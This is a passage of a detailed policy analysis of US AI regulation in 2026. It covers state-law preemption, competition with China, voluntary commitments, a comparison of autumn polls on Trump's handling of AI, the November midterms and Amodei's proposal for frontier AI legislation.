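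The comparison with privacy laws is reasonable for some AI laws but misleading for others. Privacy laws apply to almost any business that keeps customer records. A state law on the use of AI in hiring or lending could also affect thousands of ordinary employers and banks, and complying with many different versions might be expensive. But a law that requires safety tests for the most advanced models would apply to perhaps a dozen rich developers, so the worry about small businesses barely applies to it.

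Critics add that the obvious fix for the patchwork of state laws is a national standard, and that the administration tried to stop state laws before there was one. Trump's advisers would reply that they sent Congress a framework in March 2026 and Congress did not act on it. But the framework had no safety requirements for new models, so it would have removed the states' differing rules on that subject without replacing them.

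The patchwork argument did not persuade most people in one poll. In Tech Oversight's *TOP MC Trump Relationship to Big Tech topline* (2026), 57% of about 1,800 respondents thought states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, while 24% thought the federal government should prohibit them so that companies don't face a patchwork. Another 18% were unsure. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and it told respondents that Trump's December 2025 order "restricts states from enacting" AI laws. This overstated what the order could do and may have made the federal side look more heavy-handed. Still, each answer included a fair reason for choosing it, and the gap between them was 33 points.

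### The race with China

Trump has connected nearly every AI dispute to China. He said in August that China "could not be happier" about American opposition to data centers. On 20 November he told reporters that the most advanced AI must remain in American hands, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026).

This position has a serious argument behind it. Advanced AI could be decisive in war, espionage and industry. If AI systems also help build their successors, the leading country may pull further ahead, and the United States might be unable to recover a lead it gave up. Chinese developers are close enough to make this a realistic concern. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came near the best American ones, although the company had access to far fewer advanced chips.

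Whether regulation would end the United States' lead depends on how long the lead is and how long regulation would delay new models. Under its June testing scheme, the government gets up to 30 days to test a new model. If a law made such a test compulsory and developers could not start on the next model until it was over, the delays would add up to as much as four months over four generations of models. But developers would presumably continue their research during the test, so each release would come at most a month later and the delays would not accumulate.

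"We are actually 10 years ahead of China in chipmaking," Trump said in November. A delay of one month, or even four, is short compared with the lead he claimed. The administration could fairly answer that AI depends on more than chips, and that the American lead in models is far shorter than ten years. If that lead is only a few months, a four-month delay could erase it, while a one-month delay would shorten it. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against an open-ended pause than against a short test with a fixed deadline.

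Since August 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. The rules are mainly meant for political censorship and barely cover the risks that worry American researchers. But Chinese companies have produced competitive models under them, so a mandatory check before release doesn't by itself keep a country from competing.

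The American lead in chips depends partly on a binding rule. Federal law bars companies such as Nvidia from selling their most advanced AI processors to China, though Rainey notes that some ended up there anyway. A supporter of light regulation can argue that restraining a rival is different from slowing American research. Even so, better enforcement of the export ban might protect the lead more than removing safety rules at home would.

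Trump was willing to restrict the companies when he thought it would help keep AI in the country. At the same press conference, he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. He gave no details and said he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. An unpredictable tax could discourage investment as much as a safety test would, and companies would have less time to prepare for it.

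### Whether voluntary commitments work better than law

Laws go out of date quickly in a field that changes every few months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original text had barely considered. The act came into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements due to start later. Trump and the AI executives, by contrast, agreed on their self-policing accord about two weeks after the public argument over a slowdown began, and they can change it just as quickly if it turns out to be badly designed.

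They can also ignore it. The best evidence comes from the voluntary commitments AI companies made to Biden's White House in 2023. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores probably understate compliance, because a company may do more than it discloses, especially on security, but the public can't give credit for work it can't see.

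The Trump administration's own testing scheme has the same problem. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a detailed test of hacking skills could help hackers. But that does not justify withholding the basic procedure, such as who runs the tests and what happens if a model does badly.

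The testers' independence is also in doubt. Officials at the federal centre that examines AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department but is supposed to work independently. Because this White House also promotes the AI industry, a scientist with bad news about an important model might feel pressure to soften it. A defender of the arrangement could say that the president is responsible for the whole executive branch and ought to know what its experts find.

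Binding rules can be flexible too. Congress could require developers to have their models tested and leave the details to an agency, which could update the tests as often as necessary. Supporters of light regulation can reply that agencies can also be slow and cautious, and that courts now give them less freedom to interpret their powers. Congress could reduce the legal risk by stating clearly what the agency may do, but it would have to anticipate some future developments.

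The administration's argument about speed is probably its most persuasive, since nobody knows what tests a model will need in two years. But it supports flexible rules better than optional ones. It also requires people to trust the companies, and only 27% of adults in the Bentley–Gallup poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

### Whether a government should follow public opinion on AI

None of these arguments depends on how popular light regulation is, so the October poll can show whether the public supports Trump's approach but not whether the approach is right. If a mandatory test would give China the lead, it would do so even if 90% of Americans wanted the test. Similarly, if voluntary commitments fail to prevent a disaster, high public approval would not have made them good policy.

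People have long argued that governments should sometimes ignore the majority. The politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them by sacrificing it to their opinion. A modern example is the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, which raised interest rates to nearly 20% in the early 1980s, causing a deep recession and furious protests. Inflation then fell from over 13% in 1980 to under 4% in 1983, and most economists came to think Volcker had been right.

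AI looks like a good candidate for the same treatment because it is highly technical and many people have not followed the policy closely. In the September survey of likely voters, 29% were not sure what they thought of Trump's AI policy. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. But "more regulation" is too vague to be an instruction, since a president would still have to decide what to regulate and how.

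Trump can also claim a mandate, because he won the 2024 election on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. The mandate is modest, since voters choose a president for many reasons and AI was a minor issue that year, but he made his intentions public before the vote.

The main reply is that much of the dispute is about values rather than technical questions. Experts are better placed than the public to estimate the chance that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, but they have no special authority on how large a chance the country should accept in return for faster growth. That choice is much like deciding how much safety to demand from cars or nuclear plants, and the people who would live with the consequences have a strong claim to make it.

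Deferring to experts wouldn't clearly support Trump's policy either. When Volcker overruled the public, many economists shared his view. On AI, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies, and several of their chief executives, asked the government to prepare for a slowdown or begin one. Other informed people, such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, thought the risks were exaggerated. Nearly everyone who knows the industry closely has money or a reputation at stake in it. Trump can choose one group of experts over another, but he can't claim that experts as a group support his policy and that the public opposes it only out of fear.

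The public also seems to want expertise. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts, from outside both the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. Having companies police each other fits that preference poorly, and a testing centre that answers informally to the White House fits it only slightly better. A closer match would be an expert body like Volcker's Federal Reserve, which politicians set up by law and then mostly leave alone.

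People also probably wouldn't change their minds if they knew more. In the 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, majorities of both parties supported all five proposals for domestic AI rules after reading the case against them. Respondents read only a short briefing, though, and didn't know what the National Security Agency knows about a new model. If the administration has information that would change people's minds, it could publish as much of it as security allows, starting with the testing framework.

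## How other polls of October and November 2026 compare

Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI ranged from 52% to 67% in national polls from the autumn of 2026. Most of this spread comes from how pollsters treated people without an opinion. Among people with an opinion, about two-thirds disapproved in three of the four polls that asked, including the one by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). The fourth, run by a progressive polling project, found somewhat lower disapproval.

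### The other five polls

The Associated Press and NORC paid for a poll of 2,140 adults drawn from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 31% approval of Trump on AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report 67% disapproval. The results came out on 8 October, but the interviews ran from 24 to 28 September. Trump announced the self-policing accord on 29 September, so the poll can't measure the reaction to it.

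For its issue ratings, AP-NORC (2026) asks whether people approve or disapprove of "the way Donald Trump is handling" each issue on a list. It shuffles the list and reverses the order of the two answers for half of the respondents, so that neither answer gains from coming first. Almost nobody is recorded as "don't know". The margin of error is 2.9 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,140 people. This poll and the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll both found exactly 67%, which is partly luck, because two such polls could easily differ by 2 or 3 points even if opinion had not changed.

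Reuters published two Ipsos polls of registered voters. The first ran for six days and ended on 5 October, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In that poll, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration did not take the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

That question is narrower than a rating of Trump's "handling" because it is only about risks. A voter who disliked Trump's support for data centers but did not fear AI itself could disapprove of his handling and still think he took the risks seriously enough.

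In the second Reuters poll, in November, respondents did rate Trump's handling of AI. Fifty-six percent disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, which took the figures from The Independent. The other 18% did neither.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports the lowest disapproval. In its survey from 1 to 5 October, just after the accord, 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 33% approved. For its national surveys, Navigator usually polls about 1,000 registered voters from opt-in online panels.

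CNBC published the last of the five on 24 October. The results quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) are about local data centers and a pause in AI development, so they show what voters wanted, not how they rated Trump.

### Why disapproval varies so much

Disapproval was 67% in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll and 56% in the November Reuters poll. These two polls are the best pair for finding out why the results differ, because Ipsos conducted both. It drew the October sample from its KnowledgePanel, which it also used for the August poll in Reuters/Ipsos (2026) and very probably used again in November. If so, the type of panel can hardly explain the 11-point difference.

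Interviewing registered voters instead of all adults probably explains a little of the 11-point gap. In the August Reuters poll, 65% of adults and 63% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's presidency. A similar difference on AI would account for about 2 points.

Most of the rest must come from the 18% of voters who neither approved nor disapproved in November. Ipsos offers a "don't know" answer on some of its Reuters questions but not others. In August, 14% of adults chose it when asked whether the country was heading in the right direction. The question on Trump's presidency had no such answer, and Ipsos asked people who skipped it which way they leaned, so only 2% ended up without a view. The 18% is hard to explain unless the November question on AI had a "don't know" option or something like it.

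Trump's approval on AI was also lower in November, at 26% compared with 30% in October. An extra answer option would have this effect, since it draws people away from both approval and disapproval. If he had won people over between the two polls, approval should have risen as disapproval fell.

### Working out the two-way share

The two-way share leaves out everyone without an opinion, which makes these polls easier to compare.

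| Poll | Interviews | Who answered | Approve | Disapprove | Neither | Two-way share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 31% | 67% | 2% | 67/98 = 68% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | national sample | 33% | 52% | 15% | 52/85 = 61% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | 30% | 67% | 3% | 67/97 = 69% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, in EconoTimes | November | registered voters | 26% | 56% | 18% | 56/82 = 68% |

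Three of the four shares are within a point of each other. The two-way shares show no sign that Trump recovered on AI, although a reader who saw only the headlines would think he had gained 11 points in a month. The October result is also unlikely to be a quirk of the Ipsos panel, because NORC recruits its panel separately and found almost the same share.

However, the people left out might not divide like everyone else. If the 18% of voters who were undecided in November had all approved of Trump's handling, disapproval would have stayed at 56%, and if they had all disapproved, it would have been 74%. Either way a majority would have disapproved, but 68% is only a guess within that range.

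Polls on local data centers show how wrong it can be to assume that people in the middle would split like everyone else if they had to choose. CNBC found that 63% of voters opposed an AI data center near their home and 13% supported one. In late August, UMass Poll found 65% opposed and 11% in favor, with about one in four neither supporting nor opposing it. Among those who took a side, opposition was 83% and 86%. But it was only 72% in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which seems to have had no middle option. Most of the people in the middle were apparently closer to accepting a data center than to opposing it.

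The same problem is probably smaller for Trump's rating. Many people who are unsure about Trump and AI just haven't followed the subject, while someone who neither supports nor opposes a data center may have considered the arguments and found them balanced. But the unsure are likely to include more Republicans than Democrats, as they did in *Trump and AI*, the September survey of likely voters. If so, the two-way share overstates disapproval a little.

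Polls that agree can still share an error. People who refuse to join one survey panel probably refuse to join others, and if their views on AI differ from those of people who join, every poll in the table could be off in the same direction. If both Ipsos polls used the KnowledgePanel, they are also not fully independent of each other.

### Navigator's lower figure

Navigator's two-way share of 61% is 7 or 8 points below the others. About 1,000 people responded and 85% of them gave an opinion, so the margin of error on that share would be a little over 3 points. Sampling error alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

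The opt-in panel could be responsible for the autumn's lowest two-way share, but the highest, 73% in the September survey of likely voters, also came from opt-in web panels. Political bias doesn't explain the low figure either, since a progressive project would have more reason to exaggerate Trump's unpopularity than to hide it.

Another possibility is that some people gave Trump credit for the accord, which he and the executives signed two days before Navigator began interviewing. If that were the main reason, though, I'd expect more people to have heard the news.

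In the same survey, 59% of people had heard little or nothing about that week's White House events and the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". If the accord helped Trump, the effect was gone when ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos conducted its interviews a week later.

Even in Navigator's poll, disapproval of Trump on AI exceeded approval by 19 points. The four polls differ on how unpopular he was on the issue, but all found that more than half of respondents disapproved.

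### How much of the rating is about AI

In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's work on AI and 31% approved, almost the same as his overall rating as president, which was 69% disapproval and 31% approval. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, his disapproval on AI was within one point of his overall disapproval. The two pollsters used separate panels, and neither found any sign that AI was hurting Trump more than his general unpopularity would.

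Political Wire's *Trump Approval Slides to 33%* (2026) notes that 52% of adults "strongly" disapproved of Trump in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, and AP-NORC found 51%. If all of the 52% also disapproved of his handling of AI, they would make up more than three-quarters of the 67% who did. Few of them would be likely to praise any AI policy of his.

Some people judged Trump issue by issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 73% of adults disapproved of his work on the economy and 60% disapproved of his work on immigration. At least 9% disapproved of him overall but not of his work on immigration. There was no comparable group who disapproved of him overall but not of his AI policy.

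The Democrats gained little from Trump's poor rating. Only 23% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted them more on AI, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. About half of the people in each party trusted their own side. The Democrats had a clearer lead in Navigator's survey, with 32% to 23% for "Trump and Republicans", but 44% trusted neither or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

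### A better image for AI itself

Opinion of AI seems to have improved while opinion of Trump's handling of it stayed poor. Navigator found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. If both surveys had about 1,000 respondents, the 4-point rise in favourable views is within the margin of error for a change between two polls, but the 6-point fall in unfavourable views is slightly outside it.

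Republicans moved more than the public as a whole, from 47% favourable and 48% unfavourable to 54% and 39%. This may be because Trump had spent the intervening weeks praising the technology and appearing with its leading executives. But Republican opinion had been almost the same in December 2025, at 55% and 38%, so the October result could be a return to normal after an unusually bad month, when the heads of AI companies were warning the public about their own products.

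Navigator's even split differs from the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos result, in which 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society, but the polls asked different questions. A "favourable" view of AI could easily reflect someone's own experience with it. ABC News reported that adults divided 50% to 49% when the October poll asked about AI's effect on them personally, which is very close to Navigator's result.

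In Navigator's survey, 56% of people used AI at least weekly, up seven points since December, as did about a third of those who viewed it unfavourably. Large majorities liked the idea of AI that finds information faster (68%), detects cyberattacks (67%) or advances medicine (67%), but 75% worried about criminals and other bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks. These views are compatible, since the same skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

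The public knew much less about the people who had called for a slowdown. Navigator found that 83% were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei and 65% with Sam Altman. It is therefore unlikely that many people formed their opinion of AI by closely following the September argument between Trump and the executives, though people may have picked up its general message from the news.

### Disapproval, regulation and a slower pace

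News stories often group dislike of Trump's handling of AI with support for regulation and a wish to slow AI down or stop it. For example, the Reuters sentence quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) mentions voters' criticism of the government together with their wish for new regulations. Both findings are accurate, but a reader could easily assume they describe the same people.

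They can't entirely. In that poll, 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, while only a third thought the administration took the risks too lightly. At least a quarter of Republicans therefore wanted stricter rules without making that criticism of Trump. The party differences also vary a great deal between the three attitudes:

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
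|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 92% | about 32% | 60 points |
| Support stricter regulation of AI | Reuters and Ipsos, October, in 商傳媒 | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Think AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Under a new president, the first row of the table might look very different, with Republicans becoming the critics, but demand for regulation might stay about the same.

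People who support regulation also want different things from it. In the October Reuters poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition for jobs (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). In addition, 62% worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. A law requiring safety tests would address the worry about control but would not protect the job of a truck driver whose employer buys self-driving trucks.

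Majorities of voters in the same poll also wanted limits on activities that rules for AI developers would not necessarily affect. Fifty-six percent supported restrictions on building data centers, including 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. Fifty-seven percent opposed the government's use of AI to choose targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025.

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. People who think AI is developing too fast could still disagree about what to do. Some might want a pause, while others might want companies to test their models longer, or schools and employers to get more help in adapting. People can also worry about AI without being bothered by its speed. A 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico told Ortutay and Sanders that she feared people would overuse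 AI and become lazy, but that its speed "doesn't really bother me".

CNBC's poll came closer to offering a choice between policies. About 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. This is good evidence that concern about AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting to stop it, at least among Trump's most committed supporters. But the first option assumed that Congress was writing rules, so choosing it didn't mean wanting the companies left alone. It could appeal both to people who wanted strict rules soon and to people who mainly wanted development to continue.

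The same voters were much less keen on having a data center nearby than on letting AI development continue. Only 29% of MAGA supporters would support one within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose it. Among all Republicans and people who leaned Republican, support was 24%.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and a similar share said so of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on competition and economic growth, while Democrats cared more about the environment. The parties gave similar answers on innovation, human control and workers.

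People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important without choosing between them. The high figure for human control therefore doesn't measure how much growth they would give up for it. The low figure for competition with China is more informative, because most respondents didn't call that goal very important even though doing so required no trade-off and it was Trump's main argument against slowing down.

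## November and December 2026: the midterm elections and what followed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, three weeks after the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos interviews ended. Trump's poor rating on AI probably changed few votes, because hardly any voters ranked AI as their top issue and candidates of both parties campaigned against data centers. As of early December, the administration still preferred voluntary commitments, but the election could change AI policy a great deal after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

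### The Democratic victory

At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited by Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Kansas elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932. While counting continued, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats.

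Voters gave reasons for their choices that had little to do with AI. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of midterm voters in all 50 states, about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose Trump* (2026) reported that roughly half of voters said the cost of living and government corruption were crucial to their choice for Congress, and that about four in ten said they meant their vote to oppose Trump.

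### How many voters put AI first

When polls made people choose a single top issue, very few chose AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two such polls from October, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a third, by NBC News. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

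| Poll | What voters chose | Share choosing AI or data centers | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, in Hashim and colleagues | Most important issue in deciding their vote | under 0.5% | the economy (22%) |
| Reuters and Ipsos, in Hashim and colleagues | Most important problem facing the country | 3% | not reported |
| NBC News, in Reason | Most important issue facing the country | 3% | the cost of living |
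| Cygnal, in Mills | What drove their vote | 1% | not reported |

The exit polls seem to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote. Reason reports the same result from NBC's exit polls, but the two networks have shared exit polls in past elections, so both results may well come from the same interviews.

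Both findings can be true. A voter who picks the cost of living as the top issue can also call data centers a major factor, especially if they blame data centers for their electricity bill. The single-choice polls don't record AI when it is a voter's second or third concern. The exit polls count many people who would have voted the same way if no candidate had mentioned data centers.

### Why a common opinion may not change votes

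An opinion affects an election only if people care enough to vote on it. If 3% of voters had decided entirely on AI, and four in five of them had voted Democratic instead of splitting evenly, the Democratic margin would have grown by 1.8 percentage points. With Cygnal's figure of 1%, the gain would have been 0.6 points. Even the larger gain is small compared with the eight-point lead Democrats held among likely voters in October. It is also an overestimate, since many of the people most worried about AI would have voted Democratic anyway.

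Voters also have to see a difference between the parties. About half of adults in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll trusted neither party on AI, and the campaigns did little to help them choose. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired ads against tech companies or data centers. But a Trump-backed super PAC (a campaign group that can spend without limit if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate) attacked Democrats for their own links to data centers, and James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Trump, who wasn't on the ballot, was one of the few national politicians defending data centers.

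The exit polls fit this explanation. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted for Republican candidates. CBS News concluded that opposition to data centers helped Democrats, because most opponents voted Democratic. But this is weak evidence that the issue changed votes. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if nobody had switched.

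NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports a stronger result for the Democrats, with Hart Research finding that voters in battleground areas preferred them on AI data centers by 21 points. Climate Power, an advocacy group, released the poll and had an interest in presenting the issue as a winning one. The result doesn't show how many people voted because of data centers.

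However, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue didn't set Democrats apart. Alternatively, candidates in difficult districts may have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case the ads may have done no harm.

The rankings may understate AI's importance. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of pro-safety campaign groups, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters", even if there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which have rarely been top issues for most voters but have enough single-issue supporters to swing a close race. They also point out that AI ranked above crime and gun policy in the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, although under 1% of voters chose it.

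AI may have influenced the midterms mostly through other complaints. The House Democrats' campaign committee publishes suggested messages for allied groups, and those for almost half of the key races mentioned AI or data centers. One attacked Republicans for backing tax breaks for data center developers, an argument about money and favouritism as much as about technology. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a webinar that voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, not because of any particular thing AI had done.

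The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. It is plausible that AI contributed by making some voters angrier about electricity prices and corporate power, but there is no good evidence that it decided control of either house. Hashim likewise concluded that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

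### Data centers on local ballots

Local ballot measures were a much better test of opinion on data centers, because voters could oppose a data center without abandoning their party. Mills, citing the election website Ballotpedia, reports that the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 measures, while Reason, writing the day after the vote, counted 39 wins. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data center companies that seek tax breaks.

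Such votes are most likely in towns where residents have already organised against a project, so the results overstate opposition in a typical town. The votes also concern land, power and taxes rather than the safety of AI models.

These local votes could still affect the industry soon. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity, according to Hashim. Hashim expected the new Democratic governors of Georgia and Texas to restrict construction further. Other analysts expected AI spending to stay high in 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Both forecasts could be right if companies build data centers where they are still welcome.

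### The campaign groups

The best-funded industry group was Leading the Future, a super PAC supporting candidates it called "pro-AI". It had raised more than $50 million by the spring primaries, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main pro-safety operation, which campaigned for AI regulation. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies.

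Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered in November, while pro-safety groups "won big", in Hashim's words. One race is weak evidence of whether the group's spending worked. Democrats won a Senate seat in South Carolina, and a national swing large enough to do that could have defeated a well-funded opponent whatever voters thought of AI. The same swing would have improved the results of any group that backed Democrats.

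Congress members' beliefs about these groups may matter more than the groups' results. Republicans who feared a multimillion-dollar campaign against them for supporting AI rules now have less reason to worry. Hashim makes this argument, and it holds even if the industry's poor record was mostly bad luck.

### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. In September he had asked companies to slow down together, with the government's help, and he now proposed principles for federal legislation. Under these principles, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the kind of access employees have. The government could block the training or release of a dangerous model.

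Amodei's plan would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement.

Amodei had long relied on competition to spread good practices. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he says those companies then often took an interest in the practice. This approach takes time and works only on companies that want the same recruits. He now thinks that AI is advancing too quickly to depend on competition, and that only a law can make every company comply. He still opposes stopping development because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful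 AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that safe AI is possible.

Other company leaders made similar requests the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely. Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

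### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that assessments and audits are fixed costs. If they cost $5 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford them, since it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but the same expense could put a startup out of business. Sacks added that the rules would not work "at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

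Congress could avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller developers, as New York has done. Amodei calls his proposal "frontier AI legislation", and "frontier" normally refers to the most advanced models, so it probably wouldn't cover the custom models Sacks mentioned. Sacks's objection is a good reason to write the threshold carefully, but not to exempt the largest companies from testing.

An exemption would leave some risks in place, though. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of most safeguards. Covering these models would reduce that risk but impose the costs that Sacks described, so supporters of regulation can't fully address both concerns with one threshold.

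Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable. The company filed in October to sell shares to the public, and a law that kept competitors out would make those shares more valuable. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's own models and let officials block them, which investors would presumably dislike. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has also criticised the company, for warning of catastrophe while planning a record share sale that would speed up the technology.

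Some safety researchers think Amodei has asked too little of his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress, complained in October that Amodei seemed unwilling to slow down unless others did. The later six-week delay partly addresses his complaint, but Anthropic is still training more powerful models.

### The administration's position in early December

Trump issued no binding rule for AI developers after the election. In late November he was still defending data centers. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", as VandeHei and Allen put it. Most voters in November's Reuters poll still disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

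The main sign of a policy shift came before the election. In September, around the time of Xi's visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei praised. The hotline is a modest but useful form of cooperation, and it is hard to reconcile with treating AI risk as a hoax. But it places no duty on American companies.

### What the new Congress could pass

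Republicans control Congress until 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of them. Hashim expects something stronger to pass early in the new year that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models and preempt less state law. He thinks Congress might even consider strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm their models cause whether or not they were careless.

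The number of Republican votes required depends on what Trump does. The table uses Hashim's provisional totals of 56 and 261 seats and assumes that every Democrat votes in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | none |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |

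Winning the votes of four Republican senators seems quite feasible. Republicans already rejected the White House's position on AI once, when the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to protect state AI laws. But removing a moratorium is easier than agreeing on new duties for companies, and overriding a veto would require eleven Republican senators to defy their own president openly. A strong law therefore probably needs Trump's signature.

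Hashim thinks Trump might agree to AI regulation, because he hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat. Companies that expect a Democratic president after 2028 may also oppose regulation less. This is speculative, and Trump's behaviour in November offers little support for it. He seems more likely to accept regulation as part of a bargain than to change his mind about it. His administration has wanted Congress to override state AI laws since 2025, so Democrats could offer some preemption in return for mandatory tests.

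Democrats can use House committees to hold hearings and demand documents, including the administration's unpublished testing framework, without Trump's approval. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that if Democrats won, they would call AI chief executives before Congress. A Senate majority can also reject the president's nominees. Both houses can attach conditions to spending bills, and Trump would risk a government shutdown by vetoing those bills.

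### The state laws that apply meanwhile

Until Congress acts, the strictest American rules for developers of advanced AI come from three states.

| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
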